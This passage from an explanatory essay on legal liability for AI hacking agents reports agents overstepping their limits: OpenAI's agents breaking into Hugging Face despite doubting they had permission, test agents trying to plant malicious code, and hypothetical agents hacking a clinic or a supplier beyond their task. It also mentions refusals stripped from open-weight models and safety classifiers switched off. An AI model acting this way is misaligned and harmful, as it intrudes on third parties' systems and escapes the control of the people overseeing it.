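| AISI's tests of July 2026 | Probably not, because AISI found no damage | Probably not, because AISI had switched off the classifiers |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Only if OpenAI was reckless | Probably |

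In the espionage campaign, Anthropic had reason to know that Claude could hack, because it had described an earlier case that year. The dispute would be about its safeguards. Anthropic could point to its training, its detection system and the accounts it banned. A victim could reply that Anthropic improved its classifiers soon after the campaign and might have done so before it. The group's getting in wouldn't prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, since a reasonable safeguard can still fail.

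DeepSeek would have a harder time defending its safeguards, since its models reportedly had no guardrails once a user described an attack as penetration testing. But DeepSeek, the hacker in Zhuhai and GTG-1002 are all in China, where an American judgment would be difficult to enforce. If a judgment can't be enforced, the victims get no money and the attackers have little reason to stop.

The programmer who wrote ARTEX, the attack kit that criminals adopted, might count as a developer if the term includes people who build an agent's software. If it covers only companies that train models, he has no duty under the bill. He might argue that withdrawing the software was a reasonable safeguard, though attackers already had copies by then.

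AISI's agents tried to plant malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. If he had accepted it and the code had spread, AISI's decision to allow open internet access might have looked reckless. But AISI is part of a foreign government, and American courts can hear claims against such bodies only in limited circumstances. The model developers could have argued that they had provided classifiers and that a government tester had a good reason to turn them off. Third parties who suffered losses might therefore have been unable to recover them from anyone.

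The Hugging Face intrusion is the best fit for the developer's test. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills, so it can hardly deny having reason to know of them, and it had monitors that it did not apply to those runs. The operator's test is harder to meet if it depends on OpenAI's own state of mind, because the company's account of the missed warnings suggests negligence rather than recklessness. The case is much easier to make if the agents' recklessness counts, because some agents' written reasoning shows they doubted they had permission.

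The bill would also affect the case of the hypothetical thief whose agent disabled a clinic's booking system while stealing a furniture chain's records. The thief had told the agent to leave everyone else alone, so he could deny intending to enter the clinic's computers. Under the bill, prosecutors would need to prove only that he knowingly ran the agent and that he, or the agent, was reckless about the damage.

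### Modified open-weight models

The tests are most likely to leave nobody liable when several people have handled an open-weight model. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse hacking and publishes it. A programmer who finds it too cautious removes the refusals and posts the new version under a pseudonym. An accounting firm downloads this version and uses it to run an agent that collects invoices from suppliers' websites. When one website blocks the agent, the agent finds a security flaw, breaks in and copies the supplier's whole database.

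The accounting firm knowingly ran the agent, but it wanted invoices and may never have considered that the agent could hack anyone. It was perhaps negligent in not checking where the model came from, but that is not enough if the test for operators requires recklessness. The original developer can point to the refusals it trained into the model. The programmer who removed those refusals is the most obvious person to blame, but he may be impossible to identify or have no money. If nobody pays, the supplier bears the loss.

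The bill's effect depends largely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard for a model that anyone can modify. A developer can meet its duty with trained refusals if those are enough, even though users can easily remove them. If safeguards must survive modification, a developer may have no lawful way to publish a model that hacks well. This stricter standard would prevent more harm, but it would also take useful models away from defenders and researchers. Most of the burden would fall on American developers, because attackers could still download models published in other countries.

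Cloud hosting makes liability even harder to assign. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud, and raises the question of who should pay if the agent harms another company. The cloud provider can observe the agent's traffic and suspend the machine it runs on, but neither of the bill's tests obviously covers the provider.

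The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, deployers would be liable if they substantially modify or misuse a system. That would cover a company that removes a model's refusals and then runs the modified model. In the accounting firm's case, one person made the change and someone else ran the agent, so the rule might not cover the firm.

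### What a reasonable precaution costs

Judges need a way to decide whether a safeguard was reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent when its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). When a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, it is more useful to compare B with L multiplied by the reduction in P.

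The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand honest companies run agents on one developer's model. Without precautions, these agents break into 20 of 10,000 possible targets each year. Each break-in costs its victim $1 million, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. The table shows what each party could achieve by acting alone.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year | Break-ins prevented | Loss prevented |
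|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 operators | Restrict each agent to the websites it needs | $5 million | 12 | $12 million |
| The developer | Monitor all the agents for signs of hacking | $2 million | 10 | $10 million |
| The 10,000 targets | Install every patch within a day | $15 million | 14 | $14 million |

The developer can prevent break-ins most cheaply, at $200,000 each. Preventing one costs the operators about $417,000 and the targets about $1.07 million, which is slightly more than a break-in costs. The targets' precaution works best, but it is expensive because 10,000 organisations have to take it and only 20 would have been attacked.

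Even when the party that can prevent break-ins most cheaply has a duty to do so, duties on others can still be worthwhile. Once the developer monitors the agents, 10 break-ins remain. If the operators' restrictions still stop 60 per cent of these, they prevent another 6, a benefit of $6 million at a cost of $5 million. The margin is narrower, but the restrictions are still worthwhile, so in this example there is a case for duties on both operators and developers, as in the Hawley-Murphy bill. Daily patching would then prevent fewer than 3 of the 4 remaining break-ins, so it would not be worth $15 million for that purpose alone.

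Without liability, however, the developer has little financial reason to spend the $2 million, because the $10 million it would save is other people's money. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that pays for monitoring is at a disadvantage against those that don't. A rule that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage, at least within one country.

The calculation changes if the operators are criminals. Suppose each break-in earns a criminal $50,000, he has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, and the punishment is as bad for him as losing $1 million. His expected punishment is $10,000, so he goes ahead. He won't pay $5,000 to restrict his agent, because he wants the break-in. To deter him, the state would have to raise his chance of being caught above 5 per cent or make the punishment more than five times as severe. Many criminals don't calculate like this, but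 the ones who ignore the risk of punishment are even harder to deter.

The operators' row therefore disappears in a case of misuse, and the developer's monitoring becomes more important. If the criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer's row disappears too. Only the targets are left, paying $15 million to prevent losses of $14 million. Patching may still be worth the cost, because it also stops intruders who have nothing to do with these agents, and preventing one more break-in a year by anyone would cover the difference. Whether an incident is misuse or an accident therefore affects who should have a duty, because it shows which parties would take a precaution if the law required one.

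The party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost may be less to blame than anyone else involved. If a clinic could have kept out a thief's agent by installing a free update, the thief is still the one to punish. The law can require the clinic to install updates and also let it recover its losses from the thief. Likewise, a developer can have a duty to monitor its customers without sharing their guilt. If a careless developer faced the same prison term as the criminal who used its model, the law would be treating a failure to prevent harm as an intent to cause it.

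The example is also much simpler than any real case. Nobody has reliable figures for how often agents break into computer systems or how many attacks a monitor would stop, and some false alarms would disrupt the work of honest security testers. A court would have to estimate all of this after an attack, when the precaution that would have stopped it looks obvious.

### Removing an excuse

California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) sees it as part of a general movement towards holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable.

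AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing, in defense against a damages claim, that its agents chose Hugging Face themselves. A plaintiff who alleges negligence would still have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and one who relies on a law that requires intent would still have to prove intent. In the example of the accounting firm, the supplier would not have to rebut the argument about autonomy but might still lose.

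### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would apply this approach to developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers when he testified at Hawley's hearing.

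One argument for strict liability is that victims often lack access to the evidence they need. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, argues that they cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have information about the relevant design, training and safety decisions. Hugging Face's own records, for example, could not have revealed the earlier warnings at OpenAI or the monitors that OpenAI had not applied. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have needed to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused the damage.

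Strict liability also covers losses that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. In the invented example, operators and the developer prevent 16 of the 20 break-ins, and the victims of the other 4 lose $4 million. The victims would bear this loss under a negligence rule, but under strict liability the developer pays it and so has a reason to look for precautions that courts have not yet considered.

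But if the developer pays for every break-in, operators have less reason to restrict their agents. The developer could require restrictions in its contracts, which would work for honest customers but not for thieves. A developer of open-weight models can't control people who download a copy this way, and it could face unlimited claims for agents it never saw. It might stop publishing models, or buy insurance if any insurer would offer it. The Future of Life Institute's narrower proposal covers only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. That would reduce the burden on smaller developers but probably leave out the Hugging Face intrusion.

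A developer that owes more than it is worth cannot pay in full, so strict liability needs a source of money behind it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal and technology experts at an event for congressional staff discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance and limits what their operators have to pay. Under such a limit, victims or the government would bear some of the loss from a very large disaster.

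### Attributing an agent's conduct

Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose an approach closer to the law on employees. Jones Walker, another law firm, summarises their paper as saying that AI systems affect people's rights, but the law does not recognise the systems as able to bear responsibility. Gervais and Nay call such systems "phantom" agents. They would treat each one as a non-personal agent with no rights or duties of its own, and courts could attribute its conduct to identifiable people or institutions.

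This addresses the contrast between an employee and an agent. A company is already liable for some acts of its staff, and courts can attribute its employees' knowledge to it. If courts treated an agent's conduct in a similar way, OpenAI could not avoid responsibility merely because no human employee had chosen to enter Hugging Face. Reading the Hawley-Murphy operator test literally, so that the operator is liable when the agent is reckless, would have much the same effect.

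Attribution is harder when the operator and the developer are different organisations. The parties Gervais and Nay list as possibly responsible include developers, deployers, users and integrators, who combine a model with other software. The thief's agent acted for him when it copied the furniture chain's records. It is less clear whose conduct it was when the agent planted code, which the thief had forbidden and the developer had not wanted either. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee abandons his work for his own purposes, but an agent that exceeds its scope is usually still working on its assigned task. That favours attributing the planted code to the thief, even though the developer may be better placed to prevent later agents from doing the same.

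### Objections from existing law and criminal intent

Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new regulation. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his standard is closer to Trahan's draft than to current law, which often requires a victim to prove intent or carelessness.

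Ohm told the senators that state tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already provide some accountability, although he also wanted strict liability. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at the panel that the law would focus on the company's conduct and not on the model as a responsible party. Courts have also begun to treat some AI systems as products. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go forward.

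Plaintiffs are already using these laws against OpenAI. Before California filed its own lawsuit, a nonprofit had sued the company under the state's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general had sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. If these cases succeed, a new federal law will seem less necessary. Until courts have decided several cases, though, developers and operators won't know what precautions the law requires, and courts in different states may disagree.

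Contracts also create uncertainty. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine which of the two companies eventually pays, but it does not normally bar claims by people who never signed it. It may still shift the cost to an operator that can do little to inspect or correct the model.

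RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative website, opposes any liability for developers. It argues that only the people who commit a hack should be held responsible, and compares Hawley's plan to holding carmakers liable when a robber escapes in one of their cars. It also warns that heavy penalties could slow American companies in their competition with China.

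The comparison partly fits the espionage campaign, where people chose to commit a crime and used Claude to do it. But Anthropic could see its product in use and cut off the customer, which a carmaker usually can't do. The comparison doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because no person intended the hack. A rule that punishes only people who intended a hack would leave that intrusion to other laws, however careless OpenAI had been.

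The worry about criminal punishment is more convincing. Participants in the panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The Hawley-Murphy bill does not require that assumption, but it would make developers criminally liable if they merely had reason to know of an agent's abilities and lacked reasonable safeguards. An engineer could misjudge a new safeguard without consciously taking a serious risk. Reserving prison for people who acted knowingly or recklessly would answer much of this objection, and negligent companies would still face damages and court orders for failing to take precautions.
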